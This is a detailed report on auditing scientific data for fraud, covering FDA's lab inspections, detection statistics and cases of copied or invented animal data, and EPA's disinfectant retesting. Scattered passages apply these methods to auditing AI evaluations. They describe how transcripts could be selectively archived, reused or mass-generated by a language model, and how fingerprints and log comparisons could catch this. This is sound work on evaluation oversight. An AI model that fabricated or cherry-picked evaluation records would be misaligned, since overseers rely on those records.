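Every inspection should include an audit of at least one completed study. FDA's *Part III*, an older edition of the instructions, sets out the steps. If possible, the inspector goes with staff to fetch the data from the archive, which also tests whether the archive works.

*Protocol against report.* The inspector first checks that the laboratory followed its protocol, which specifies the animals' species, age, number and weight range, how staff would assign them to dose groups, how they would prepare the doses and which tissues they would examine. The inspector compares each of these with the methods in the report. This comparison would have caught that the naproxen study ended early, at 22 months.

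*Report against raw data.* Next, the inspector samples the raw data and checks whether the report reflects them accurately and completely. The samples include body weights, food consumption, dosing, blood and urine tests, eye examinations and post-mortem notes. Blank fields on a form need a written explanation. The inspector also checks whether staff calibrated the equipment before, during and after the study and whether the report deals with any breakdowns. If the laboratory issued an interim report on a long study, its findings, such as any tumors, should agree with those in the final report.

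*Tracing individual animals.* The inspector then selects some animals and follows each one through all its records, from delivery to the final examination of its tissues. The inspector starts with the control group, which received none of the test article, and the highest-dose group. A harmful substance should produce the clearest difference between these two groups, so errors in their records could distort the study's conclusion most.

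Suppose rat 14, which weighed 312.4 grams on day 29, was in the high-dose group. The inspector finds it in the delivery records, the quarantine log and the list that assigned animals to groups. Its weights should rise smoothly, or the file should include a reason why they don't. On day 60 a technician noted a lump on its left side. The post-mortem notes should describe a mass in the same place or give a reason for its absence. If there was a mass, there should also be a tissue sample from it and a diagnosis in the pathologist's report. If the notes describe a healthy animal, somebody may have missed the mass, examined the wrong rat or made up the notes. The inspector would then check neighboring animals to see whether two rats had been swapped.

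*Specimens against report.* Finally, the inspector examines a sample of the preserved tissues and slides in the archive and compares their number and labels with the report. If the report describes liver slides from all ten rats in a group and the archive holds seven, the laboratory has to account for the other three. An inspector can count slides without being a pathologist, but the count doesn't show whether the pathologist read them correctly.

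If inspectors come across suspicious records that they can't copy or review at once, they call headquarters for instructions on how to preserve them.

Inspectors now do much of this work on a screen. The 2022 law explicitly requires a laboratory to give them access to its electronic records and to the systems that hold, analyze or transfer the data. According to FDA, a laboratory should be ready to provide that access when inspectors arrive, and inspectors can view audit trails as well as the records. If they had only exported copies, they would have to trust whoever made the export.

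Most of these steps have a close equivalent for an AI evaluation. An auditor could compare the evaluation plan with the system card, recalculate a published percentage from the scoring logs, and follow selected tasks from the first prompt through the transcript to the final score. The auditor would count transcripts where an FDA inspector counts specimens. If a system card reports 1,800 scenarios, the archive should hold at least one transcript for each, along with any discarded transcripts and the developer's reason for discarding them.

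### Form 483 and the three classifications

Before leaving, the lead inspector goes over the findings with the laboratory's management. The inspector lists any significant problems on Form 483, which is for what FDA calls "observations of objectionable conditions and practices". The inspector leaves off problems that the laboratory had already found and corrected through its own procedures, and minor lapses that happened once and had no effect on the data. Leaving off corrected problems gives the laboratory a reason to look for its own mistakes. Because of both exclusions, some problems may have occurred even if the inspector lists none.

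The laboratory doesn't have to reply, but if it does so in writing within 15 business days, FDA will generally consider the reply before deciding what to do next. FDA recommends that the laboratory address each observation separately, state whether it agrees, and describe what it has done or will do, by when, and how it will know the fix worked.

The inspector writes a report for the center, which puts the inspection into one of three classes:

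- *No action indicated* means that inspectors found no problems or only insignificant ones.
- *Voluntary action indicated* means that they found problems but FDA will leave the laboratory to correct them.
- *Official action indicated* means that the problems are serious enough to justify regulatory action, such as a warning letter.

FDA publishes the classification, which describes how well the laboratory complied with the rule. It doesn't determine whether a particular study is usable, so a center can reject one study from a laboratory that otherwise did well.

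### Refusal and disqualification

FDA rejects a laboratory's studies if the laboratory refuses inspection. Admitting inspectors but withholding the master schedule, the code key or the written procedures also counts as refusal. If IBT withheld its list of studies today, as its lawyers once advised, it would risk having those studies rejected.

An applicant may still have to submit the results of a rejected study, because Part 58 leaves in place any other legal duty to do so. Otherwise a sponsor could avoid submitting a study that made its product look dangerous by having the laboratory turn inspectors away.

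The most severe penalty under the rule is disqualification of the whole laboratory. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987), an amended text of Part 58, requires the agency to establish that the laboratory broke the rules, that the violations damaged the validity of its studies, and that lesser measures, such as warnings or the rejection of single studies, have failed or would probably fail. The laboratory can ask for a hearing before it is disqualified.

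After a disqualification, FDA may presume that the laboratory's earlier studies are unacceptable, and anyone who relies on one may have to show that the problems that led to the disqualification did not affect it. FDA can extend this review to products it has already approved, but it won't consider studies begun after the disqualification unless it reinstates the laboratory. A sponsor can also drop a laboratory on its own initiative, but if a study from that laboratory was part of an application to FDA, the sponsor must notify the agency and explain why.

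All of these penalties work because the sponsor needs FDA's approval. A developer that publishes a system card without seeking anyone's permission would lose little if an auditor refused to consider its evaluation. The threat of refusal would deter developers only if a license, a government contract or some other decision depended on that evaluation.

### What inspectors found from 2020 to 2024

FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* gives the number of GLP inspections that reached a final classification each year. It also counts remote assessments, which FDA introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic and doesn't consider inspections.

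| Fiscal year | GLP inspections | No action | Voluntary action | Official action | Remote GLP assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 | 20 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 2021 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 2022 | 33 | 21 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 2023 | 29 | 16 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 2024 | 44 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 155 | 91 | 54 | 10 | 31 |

About 59 percent of the inspections ended with no action, 35 percent with voluntary action and 6 percent with official action. In 2024 FDA classified none as official action, the most serious class, but half as voluntary action, compared with 29 percent over the previous four years. One year's figures are weak evidence of a change. FDA counts an inspection in the year it settles the classification, not the year of the visit, and its officials have said that the most serious cases in clinical research generally take longer to settle. If GLP cases are similar, some problems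 that inspectors found in 2024 may appear in later figures.

The most common observations on GLP inspections include missing written procedures, poorly maintained or uncalibrated equipment, and departures from plan that nobody authorized or documented. They also include quality assurance units that failed to notice unauthorized changes to protocols, and study directors who failed to make sure that staff recorded and verified all the data accurately. Fabrication is not on the list, but FDA summarizes observations by the rule the laboratory broke, so an invented weight could be counted as inaccurate recording.

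GLP inspections are a small share of FDA's research inspections. They made up 44 of the 1,076 that FDA classified in 2024, while 609 were of clinical investigators, the doctors who run trials on patients. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* puts the total for fiscal 2025 at more than 1,000 at the time of writing, but gives no figure for GLP. All ten warning letters that the research inspection program issued in 2025 went to clinical investigators.

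We also don't know what share of laboratories FDA inspects. FDA's *Nonclinical Laboratories Inspected under Good Laboratory Practices* has data through April 1, 2026, but it omits laboratories that FDA has never visited, and FDA warns against compiling official counts from it. FDA classified an average of 31 inspections a year, so it could have visited about 62 different laboratories every two years if it inspected none of them twice in that time. If many more laboratories than that do GLP work for FDA, the agency has been missing its two-year target. The pandemic lowered the average, and at 2024's rate FDA could visit 88 laboratories in two years.

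### Too few inspectors

GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) examines FDA's difficulty in hiring and keeping inspectors. GAO looked at clinical research on drugs and excluded nonclinical studies, so its numbers do not cover GLP inspections. But the same specialized group of inspectors handles both kinds of inspection, so a staff shortage is likely to affect both.

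Clinical research inspections peaked in fiscal 2017 and then fell by nearly half. FDA carried out 354 fewer in 2022 than in 2019, which its officials blamed on the pandemic and a lack of inspectors. The group that does these inspections had 108 inspectors in 2018, 86 in 2022 and, after a burst of hiring, 102 in 2023. Officials told GAO that they would need about 220 to meet the agency's needs for clinical research alone. From 2018 to 2023, 73 inspectors left and 67 joined. Some left for better-paid jobs in industry. New inspectors need up to a year of training before they can do even basic domestic inspections on their own.

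GAO also found that inspectors and the drug center often disagreed about how serious a problem was. From 2012 to 2020, the center gave a milder classification to nearly 60 percent of the inspections for which inspectors had recommended official action. In the end, only 3 percent of all clinical research inspections were classified as warranting official action. Six of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed thought that some of those they had inspected were escaping accountability. FDA officials replied that people often produce missing documents after the visit, and that conduct that violates one study's protocol may be allowed under another's. They added that reviewers can exclude doubtful data regardless of the classification. According to a preliminary FDA analysis, reviewers recommended excluding data, asking for more information, or a similar step for 21 percent of the brand-name drug applications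 that involved inspections from 2015 to 2019.

If the drug center treats GLP inspections similarly, the ten official-action cases in the table understate how often inspectors thought they had found something serious. GAO didn't re-examine the cases, so we can't tell from its figures who was right.

### Remote assessments

In a remote assessment, FDA staff request records, interview people by video or watch a live video of the site. Since 2023, the law has allowed FDA to demand clinical research records before an inspection or in place of one, but participating by video is still voluntary. FDA treats nonclinical laboratories as subject to the same kind of record requests.

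Nine of the 15 inspectors who spoke to GAO preferred to visit in person, and none preferred to work remotely. Seven had found that obtaining and reading the documents took at least as long as a visit. Some pointed out that people at the site have time to edit or create documents between the request and the delivery, which would be a serious weakness in an audit of a laboratory already suspected of fraud. In a GLP audit, a remote inspector also can't count the slides in the archive or check whether a caged rat has a tag.

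Remote auditing suits AI evaluations better than laboratory studies, because the transcripts and logs are already digital. A developer could still edit them, but could remove most of that opportunity by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file with an outsider when the run ends. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and practically any later change would produce a different code. The auditor could then detect an edit remotely, but not a transcript that was already false when the developer made the fingerprint.

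### The odds of finding one false record

Inspectors read only a sample of a study's records. The following calculation, which is the author's and not FDA's, illustrates how much a sample can reveal.

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false and an auditor picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of being genuine, so the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one false record is therefore

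1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the records are false, an auditor who checks 50 has about a 39 percent chance of coming across one, and an auditor who checks 300 has about a 95 percent chance. The size of the study hardly affects these chances as long as the sample is a small part of it, but they fall sharply when false records are rarer. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 300 gives only a 26 percent chance, and the auditor would have to check about 3,000 to reach 95 percent.

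The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every false record, but an invented weight of 312.4 grams looks exactly like a real one. If the auditor recognizes only one false record in ten, the chance of detecting at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95 percent to 26 percent, the same as if false records were ten times rarer.

It also assumes that the auditor picks each record separately. In a study with 100 rats and 100 records for each rat, a technician might invent every record for one rat, making 1 percent of the records false, as before. An auditor who picks 300 records at random from the whole study will almost certainly pick a false one, but may see nothing wrong with it. An auditor who picks three rats at random and reads all 300 of their records has only a 3 percent chance of including the rat with invented records, but if it is included, the auditor is much more likely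 to notice contradictions in its file. FDA's procedure combines the two methods by sampling each type of record and tracing a smaller number of animals from start to finish.

FDA's inspectors favor important studies and the dose groups where an error would do the most harm, rather than choosing entirely at random. This is sensible for protecting the public, but it means nobody can use the results to estimate how common false records are across all studies. A dishonest laboratory can also predict which files to prepare most carefully.

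An auditor of AI evaluations can avoid some of these limits by using a program to read every transcript in the archive, recalculate all the scores, and flag runs that ended early or tasks that someone ran several times. It is still difficult to recognize a false or misleading transcript and to find out about any that never reached the archive.

### Deterrence and detection

The possibility of an inspection can deter fraud even if inspectors catch little of it, but the chance of being caught can be very small. Suppose a laboratory has finished 200 studies since the last visit, and 1 percent of the records in one of them are false. Inspectors pick two studies at random and check 300 records in each. They have a 1 percent chance of picking the study with the false records, and if they do, a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of them. Assuming, generously, that inspectors would recognize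 a false record when they saw it, FDA has slightly less than a 1 percent chance of finding the fraud. If the laboratory did the same thing before every visit, ten visits over twenty years would still give FDA only about a 9 percent chance of catching it at least once.

Those odds would deter a laboratory that cared only about money if it expected discovery to cost it more than about a hundred times the gain from a single fraud. That could be true of a contract laboratory, which might save the cost of repeating one study and lose all its customers. It is less plausible for a technician who makes up a Sunday weighing to avoid coming in. She doesn't own the business, and she probably thinks more about whether her supervisor or the quality assurance unit will notice on Monday than about an FDA visit sometime in the next two years. The inspection program affects her indirectly, by giving management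 a reason to keep those internal checks going.

The chance of detection would be higher than these odds if inspectors had a tip or a suspicious report to guide them, as Gross did, and lower if the false records were consistent with one another.

The classifications don't measure how much FDA deters dishonesty. If only 6 percent of inspections lead to official action, that could be because laboratories are mostly honest, perhaps because they expect inspectors, or because inspectors miss most of the dishonesty. A regulator could begin to distinguish between these explanations by auditing some randomly chosen studies each year, and by giving its auditors files with planted errors to see how many they find.

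## Falsified data after the rules: Craven Laboratories and the device-testing laboratories of 2024 to 2026

Craven Laboratories of Austin, Texas, had a quality assurance unit, as GLP requires. A federal grand jury later charged the unit's head, several technicians, and the laboratory's owner, Don Allen Craven.

Craven Laboratories measured the pesticide residue left on crops. EPA relies on these measurements to decide how much residue to allow in food. Craven's staff wrote false entries in their notebooks and adjusted instruments by hand to get the readings they wanted. An auditor who compared a report with the instrument's output could have found that they matched, because both were false.

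EPA announced its investigation on March 1, 1991. Monsanto later said that EPA acted after a task force of pesticide companies found irregularities. Monsanto has an interest in crediting the industry, but if its account is right, customers noticed the fraud before government inspectors did. According to a March 1991 press report, Craven had done analyses for 262 companies. At least 48 chemicals had won approval with the help of its fraudulent work.

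Craven pleaded guilty in December 1993, four days into his trial, and received a five-year prison sentence. Fourteen former employees also admitted guilt. The court fined the laboratory $15.5 million and ordered it to pay $3.7 million in restitution, and eleven multinational companies sued over their losses. GLP's division of work should make it hard for anyone to falsify a study alone, but it gave little protection at Craven Laboratories because so many people took part.

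### From a general warning to rejected data

Medical device makers hire contract laboratories for biocompatibility tests, which check whether a device's materials irritate or poison the body or cause allergies. In February 2024 FDA warned device makers that a growing number of submissions contained unreliable data from outside laboratories, including many in China and India. Most new devices reach the American market after FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and the agency said it could not make that finding from such data. Within weeks, according to the trade site MedTech Dive, FDA inspected two laboratories in China. It inspected a third in January 2025.

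| Laboratory | FDA inspection | Warning letter | Rejection of all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Link Technology Testing, Tianjin | February 26 to March 6, 2024 | September 10, 2024 | February 26, 2025 |
| Sanitation & Environment Technology Institute of Soochow University (SDWH), Suzhou | March 6 to 15, 2024 | September 10, 2024 | Announced May 22, 2025 |
| CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection, Suzhou | January 6 to 14, 2025 | June 25, 2025 | June 12, 2026 |

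FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* names all three laboratories and links to the rejection letters. Lachman Consultants, which advises drug and device companies, dates the notice to June 25, 2026, when two of the three letters were more than a year old. FDA concluded that each laboratory had copied results from other studies or created "falsified or otherwise invalid data".

Other laboratories have received warning letters without a finding of copying. One was in India, according to the law firm Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026).

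### What inspectors saw

At Mid-Link, inspectors noticed that many animals in the same study had gained exactly half a gram between weighings. When asked, the company's president and a study director agreed that this was impossible. The study director said that when technicians couldn't get a steady reading from the scale, they took the previous day's weight and added a number. FDA's warning letter, *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), reports that the laboratory's own investigation had reached the same conclusion, but the final report still included the invented weights.

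SDWH had also found duplicated data on its own, in its reports on cytotoxicity tests, which check whether a material kills cells in a dish. It retrained the people who edited reports, but not the study directors or quality assurance staff who had signed them. The laboratory still had not amended the reports when the inspectors left, and FDA's *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024) says it was unclear whether the clients knew.

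The same inspection uncovered a way of selecting data that an ordinary study audit would miss. SDWH's plate reader produced six results for each group of cells. A technician chose five, copied them onto a form, and used those in the analysis. The laboratory archived the form as its raw data, so when quality assurance staff compared the report with the form, the two matched. Inspectors found the sixth result only because they looked at the plate reader's electronic file. An AI evaluator could likewise run a task six times and archive five transcripts, and an auditor would have to start from the harness's log to notice.

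Inspectors found that staff at CCIC Huatongwei had photocopied six pages of source data and reused them across nine guinea pig studies under four study directors. The pages covered animal preparation, dosing, observations and results, and included the technicians' signatures. In studies of materials implanted in rabbit muscle, whole weeks of observations looked like photocopies of one sheet with a new week number and date. The laboratory also wrote its final reports from templates that already contained the results and conclusions. Its master schedule left out 14 of the 26 studies that the inspectors asked for.

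FDA told CCIC Huatongwei on December 27 that it would inspect the laboratory. On or about January 5, the day before the inspectors arrived, somebody modified every study folder on the archivist's portable drive. Staff said they had been adding protocols and sample forms that they had never archived, according to FDA's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025). That may be true, but it shows how much a laboratory can change its records before an announced inspection.

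Inspectors can catch some fraud only by being present when it happens. *FDA warns companies for GLP, CGMP, and marketing violations*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes a January 2025 inspection of Jiangsu Kerbio, another Chinese laboratory. An FDA investigator watched an employee fill in observations and weights for the first 26 days of a study that was still running. Records the laboratory produced later that day had weights for only 5 of 20 animals in the second week and none in the third. If the investigator had come a month later, the forms might have been complete. The company said it would stop testing for FDA submissions for at least three years.

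### How FDA detected the copying

FDA based its later findings largely on analysis of the reports that device makers had sent it. Some anomalies were visible within a single study. In CCIC Huatongwei's data, guinea pigs' weights rose in almost straight lines, whereas real animals grow less evenly because they eat more on some days than on others and react differently to handling. The laboratory's data also showed mice gaining weight at every weighing. For a pig study at Mid-Link, FDA (2025) called both the bleeding assessments and the weight gains implausible.

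Other results were suspicious because they included no adverse reactions. FDA had received more than a hundred of CCIC Huatongwei's reports on the guinea pig maximization test, which checks whether a material causes skin allergy (FDA, 2026). The test involves injecting an irritant that often leaves wounds, but the reports, which covered more than a thousand animals, recorded "no abnormal signs". Seven implantation studies had used 84 rabbits with 560 implantation sites, and the records showed no bleeding, discharge or any other reaction.

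The strongest evidence of copying came from comparing reports with one another. Mid-Link had submitted identical sets of starting weights for different groups of guinea pigs on different dates. At CCIC Huatongwei, guinea pigs' weights before and after treatment matched those in tests of other devices, and sometimes the animals' identification numbers matched too.

CCIC Huatongwei replied that animals of similar weight, raised in similar conditions, would grow alike, and that poor animal welfare might have contributed. FDA answered that even a tightly controlled environment would not produce identical pairs of weights, and that poor care would probably make weights vary more. The laboratory admitted that staff had signed, dated and photocopied blank forms to save time, but said technicians then filled them in with real observations. This could explain the identical signatures, but not why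 the handwritten slashes in the "abnormal symptoms" column were also identical. The laboratory also sent FDA test reports on its animals and their environment, but several came from SDWH, whose data FDA was already rejecting.

A match between two animals can still be a coincidence, especially in a large collection of reports. Suppose, for illustration, that a guinea pig can start at any of 300 weights, read to a tenth of a gram between 300 and 330 grams, and gain any of 200 amounts, all equally likely. Two animals would then share both weights once in 300 × 200 = 60,000 comparisons. Two reports with 30 animals each allow 30 × 30 = 900 comparisons, so the expected number of matches between them is

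900 ÷ 60,000 = 0.015

A hundred reports form 4,950 pairs, and chance alone would produce about 74 matches among them, so a single match proves nothing. But the chance that even one pair would share three or more matching animals is only about 0.3 percent. Real weights cluster around an average, which makes coincidences more common, so an analyst should calculate the odds from the spread actually seen in guinea pigs. FDA's argument likewise rested on how often the pairs matched.

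### What one client's auditor cannot see

The letters don't quite establish that FDA compared submissions from different sponsors. FDA told CCIC Huatongwei that the matching weights came from reports on "other devices", without identifying the manufacturers. Its letter to Mid-Link mentions different dates and studies, but not different clients. However, a contract laboratory with more than a hundred reports before FDA very probably wrote them for many customers, so FDA probably did compare submissions from different companies.

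FDA could compare data from different companies' studies, whether or not it did so in these cases, because every company that wants to sell a device in the United States sends its data to the same agency. An auditor working for one device maker normally sees only that client's studies. If the laboratory has copied guinea pig data from another client's study, the report will match the raw data, the raw data will be signed and dated, and the auditor will have no second file to compare them with.

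An inspector can make some of these comparisons in the laboratory's archive, as FDA inspectors did when they found the photocopied pages, but the archive has to be complete. At CCIC Huatongwei, inspectors first asked for 21 study records and found only seven in the archive room.

### Blood samples that are too much alike

Falsified data has also affected bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug enters the blood at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. Volunteers usually take both versions, some days apart, and a laboratory measures the drug in a series of blood samples taken after each dose. FDA inspectors found that Semler Research, a contract laboratory in Bangalore, had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples. In April 2016 FDA told companies to repeat the studies Semler had done for them.

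Substitution can make a poor copy of a drug look equivalent, because the laboratory can measure the same blood twice and report it under two labels. An analyst can check for this by dividing any one volunteer's concentrations by another's at each time point and seeing how much the ratio changes. The ratio normally drifts, because one person absorbs or clears the drug faster than the other. If both curves came from the same blood, it stays at 1 apart from measurement error. If somebody diluted the second set of samples by a fifth to disguise them, it stays close to 0.8, so the analyst should look for any constant ratio, not only equal values.

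Two curves from each of 24 volunteers make 48 curves, or 1,128 pairs. In 24 of those pairs, both curves come from the same person, so some resemblance is natural. The analyst picks out the closest matches among the other 1,104 pairs and asks for the original instrument files and the records of how staff handled the samples. As with the guinea pigs, a suspicious match is a reason to look at the records, though a close match is less surprising when more pairs are compared.

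### Rejecting everything from a laboratory

FDA now rejects all study data from the three laboratories, including data from studies in which it has found nothing wrong. This rejection has an effect similar to disqualification, the formal penalty in Part 58, but FDA imposed it by letter after giving each laboratory the evidence and a chance to explain. The rejection lasts until each laboratory shows that it has dealt with its problems.

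Rejecting only the studies with matching data could miss other copied studies, because FDA can detect a copy only if it has both versions, and a laboratory may have copied from a study that no client ever submitted. FDA had asked Mid-Link and CCIC Huatongwei whether their other studies had similar anomalies. Mid-Link promised an investigation but did not answer, and CCIC Huatongwei looked only at the studies FDA had named. After that, FDA had little basis for telling the good studies from the bad, and little reason to give the laboratories the benefit of the doubt.

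Device makers who did nothing wrong may have to pay another laboratory to repeat the tests on new animals, which delays their products. Lachman Consultants' *Two Chinese Testing Labs Come Under Serious FDA Scrutiny* (2025) says that in such cases FDA has required companies to repeat the questionable studies elsewhere or justify relying on them, sometimes after it had approved the product. FDA acknowledges that unreliable data hurts sponsors, delays patients' access to devices and can disrupt supplies.

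Sponsors also learn of the problem late. FDA sent Mid-Link a letter with its evidence of copying on December 30, 2024. *FDA admonishes Chinese device testing lab for falsified studies, copied data* (Mezher, 2025) notes that FDA did not publish that letter. The rejection became public only in March. A company that hired Mid-Link in January could have read the September warning letter, which was a good reason to choose another laboratory, but it could not have known about the copied results.

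FDA says sponsors must choose their contractors carefully and "independently verify all testing results" before submitting them. This is reasonable up to a point. A sponsor who asked Mid-Link for individual weights could have noticed all the half-gram gains, and one who asked CCIC Huatongwei for the observation sheets could have seen the same slashes week after week. To find SDWH's missing sixth result, a sponsor would have needed the electronic file. No sponsor could have recognized data from another company's guinea pigs. Short of running the test again, sponsors can't catch everything that FDA caught, which is a good reason for FDA to keep comparing submissions itself and to publish its suspicions sooner.

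It also assumes that the sponsor wants to find the problem. The sponsor needs a clean report, and it has nothing to gain from spending time and money on a close look unless FDA is likely to look too. In one SDWH study, the laboratory changed the name of the test material in the final report at the sponsor's request, without recording a reason. FDA noted that the old and new names referred to plastics so different in texture and color that nobody could have confused them, but it didn't accuse the sponsor of anything.

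### Outside evaluators paid by the developer

An outside evaluator hired by an AI developer is in much the same position as a contract laboratory. It has its own staff and reputation, but the developer chooses and pays it. An evaluator under pressure to finish before a release could reuse transcripts from an earlier model, or start from last year's report with the conclusion already written. The developer might not notice, and might not check carefully if the result was favorable.

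Anyone who held transcripts from many evaluations for different developers could search them for copies, as FDA does. Developers would probably resist sharing transcripts, because they can reveal unreleased abilities or dangerous information. Evaluators could instead deposit cryptographic fingerprints of their transcripts. Matching fingerprints would expose exact copies, the equivalent of CCIC Huatongwei's photocopies, without revealing the text. This method would miss a copy that had been edited even slightly.

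Identical results are also weaker evidence of fraud in AI evaluations than in guinea pig studies, because a model can legitimately give the same short answer twice, and some settings make it repeat itself almost word for word. Two different models producing the same long transcript would be much more suspicious. A careful fraudster could avoid duplicates by having a language model write thousands of varied, plausible transcripts. FDA's comparisons mostly caught people who had copied lazily, and a laboratory that invented each weight from a realistic growth curve might have passed.

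When the model runs on the developer's computers, comparing the evaluator's list of runs with the developer's usage logs can also expose invented runs. If the evaluator reports 1,800 runs and the logs show 900, the evaluator or the developer has to explain the difference. The check is only useful if an auditor can see both sets of records, because a developer that likes the result has no reason to report the discrepancy.

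## When the government runs the test itself: disinfectants and drug samples

Repeating a test can expose a false result even when a forger has made all the records agree. The U.S. government tested disinfectants itself, on and off, from 1946 until 2017.

EPA registers disinfectants as pesticides and requires their manufacturers to submit test results showing that the products work, because a hospital cleaner can't see whether the bacteria on a bed rail are dead. It doesn't require manufacturers of most other pesticides to submit such results, because buyers can see whether the pests died.

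### Passing results only

The Department of Agriculture began testing disinfectants, and EPA later took over the work at a laboratory in Beltsville, Maryland. EPA stopped in the summer of 1982 without publicity, according to Groschel's *Caveat Emptor*, an editorial for hospital infection-control staff. GAO's *EPA Lacks Assurance They Work* (1990) lists money as the main reason. EPA also told Congress that it had been testing too little and was giving the public a false sense of security. It expected states, hospitals and the industry to take over, but GAO found that only five states and no hospitals were testing disinfectants.

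GAO thought that audits could not fill the gap, because a company could repeat the standard test until its product passed and submit only that result. The test is short and its results vary. A technician dries bacteria onto small cylinders, dips them in the disinfectant, puts each in its own tube of broth and checks for growth. The product passes if no more than one tube in 60 shows growth. Representatives of two companies told GAO that they had obtained both passes and failures and submitted only the passes. One EPA auditor happened to find failing results for a popular household product whose registration file contained only passing ones. Laboratories kept no tubes or other physical evidence, and they chose which records to show the auditors.

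GAO concluded that EPA could discover selective or invented data only by testing the product. This slightly overstates the case, because a complete, numbered list of test runs would also reveal failed runs that had been left out. But EPA had no such list, and it knew of only 12 of the 92 laboratories that had produced the data.

### How EPA chose and collected products

EPA started the Antimicrobial Testing Program in 1991 in response to GAO's report. EPA laboratories, or state laboratories under contract, tested products that were already registered. The program covered sterilants, hospital disinfectants, and tuberculocides (which kill tuberculosis bacteria), but not sanitizers, which only reduce the number of germs. EPA finished testing the sterilants in 1993.

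EPA meant to test every hospital disinfectant and tuberculocide, so it didn't rank them by risk. By July 2010 it had tested 379 of 656 hospital disinfectants, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Assure Effectiveness of Antimicrobial Pesticide Products* (2010). The 23 failed products that the reviewers examined had been registered an average of 14 years before they were tested. EPA replied that it had probably tested most of the products hospitals used. Manufacturers had declared 143 products out of production, and EPA found only about 5 percent of those for sale online.

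At first, federal and state inspectors collected the samples, which was slow and expensive. In December 2008 EPA began asking manufacturers to ship samples voluntarily. The number of hospital disinfectants tested rose from 25 in 2009 to 114 in 2010 and 85 in 2011, then fell to 16, 8, 3 and finally 1 in 2015. EPA explained that it had stopped actively requesting samples while it waited for a better test method. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs a Risk-Based Strategy to Assure Continued Effectiveness of Hospital-Level Disinfectants* (2016) reports that some manufacturers were also unwilling to send samples, and that staff worried others might prepare "special" batches. Once a product passed, EPA listed it online as effective and usually did not test it again.

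### What failed, and what EPA did about it

From 2004 to 2009, more than a third of the hospital disinfectants that EPA tested failed, as did half of the tuberculocides. EPA's *Antimicrobial Testing Program* (2012) reports that the agency had confirmed 68 percent of the hospital disinfectants it tested as effective and was taking action on the other 32 percent.

These figures don't measure what share of the disinfectant in hospitals was useless, because EPA didn't draw its samples at random or weight them by sales. It also tested with at least 1,000 times as many bacteria as hospital surfaces usually carry, so a product that narrowly failed might still have worked on a bed rail. State results from 1983 to 1989 show how much the choice of products and standards can affect failure rates. In Florida, 22 percent of samples failed, compared with only 2 percent in Mississippi, but Florida concentrated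 on hospital products and those that often failed, while Mississippi picked products at random and used an easier test.

EPA's response depended on the number of tubes with growth. If two or three had growth, the company could retest the product, remove the claim from the label or cancel the registration. Four or more called for enforcement, such as a fine or an order to stop sales. The EPA Office of Inspector General drew a random sample of 24 failed products, but the file for one had been lost in a flood. Of the other 23, EPA had referred 12 for enforcement, and nine of those manufacturers recalled the product, paid a fine or did both. The remaining 11 went through the milder process. Five of these were still waiting for a retest, on average 3.8 years after the first test, and were probably still on sale.

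Voluntary shipping made enforcement harder. To penalize a company, EPA needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who held the sample from collection to testing. Without one, the company can argue that something contaminated the sample on the way. EPA hadn't asked for this record in its letters. Of 32 shipped products that failed, EPA handled 25 without enforcement. It had planned to send inspectors to collect new samples of the worst failures, those with growth in ten or more tubes, but it collected none in fiscal 2010.

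### Why a failed retest doesn't prove fraud

A manufacturer can submit honest data and later sell a product that fails a retest. The disinfectant may weaken in storage, or a factory may mix a bad batch. Other companies also sell many registered disinfectants under their own names, sometimes hundreds of versions of one product, and one of those companies may get the formula wrong. In each case the retest correctly identifies a bad sample, but the original study may have been sound.

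The test can also give inconsistent results. In one study comparing laboratories, three of four manufacturers unknowingly failed their own products. Some manufacturers argued that the method was unreliable, and some officials suspected them of attacking it to protect weak products. GAO could not separate valid criticism from self-interest. The dispute was still going on twenty years later, and Inside EPA's *IG Criticism Of Antimicrobial Regime Dodges Key Test Method Controversy* (2011) reports that the inspector general apparently sidestepped it.

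Some variation would remain even if every laboratory worked perfectly. Suppose each tube has a chance *q* of showing growth, independently of the others. The chance that a product passes, with growth in no more than one of 60 tubes, is

(1 − q)^60 + 60q(1 − q)^59

If q is 2 percent, the product passes about 66 percent of the time. An honest company could test it once, pass and register it, and EPA would still have a 34 percent chance of failing the identical product. A company that allowed itself three attempts would have a 96 percent chance of at least one pass to submit. EPA can't tell from a single failed retest which of these companies it is dealing with. A failure with growth in four or more tubes is more informative about the product, because this one would produce that result only about 3 percent of the time. EPA therefore has good reason to reserve the harsher response for such failures,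 although they still don't show what the company knew.

Two laboratories may also disagree because they used different methods. One disinfectant killed tuberculosis bacteria in ten minutes under one approved method but needed more than five times as long under another, and EPA could not explain the difference. Florida once found that a product failed a test for killing fungi but could not act, because EPA had registered the product based on a different test.

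### Suspension in 2017

In 2016 the EPA Office of Inspector General recommended suspending the program. EPA was already reviewing the evidence for all older disinfectants as part of re-registering them, and the office considered it redundant to test a few products a year at the same time. It wanted EPA to resume periodic testing after the review and focus on the greatest risks. For example, the program had never tested claims that a product killed *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium linked to 14,000 American deaths a year.

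EPA agreed and suspended the program in November 2017. According to the suspension notice, *Antimicrobial Testing Program*, the agency would rely on new and existing manufacturer studies gathered through re-registration. Re-registration could replace weak old studies with better ones, but it did not make the testing program redundant, because it could not show whether the bottles on sale matched the product studied or whether a company had left out its failures.

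In 2019, EPA proposed a replacement that would cover about 850 hospital disinfectants, with testing to begin in 2022. EPA's page *Antimicrobial Performance Evaluation Program*, last updated in June 2025, still describes the plan as a draft.

### FDA's samples and surveys

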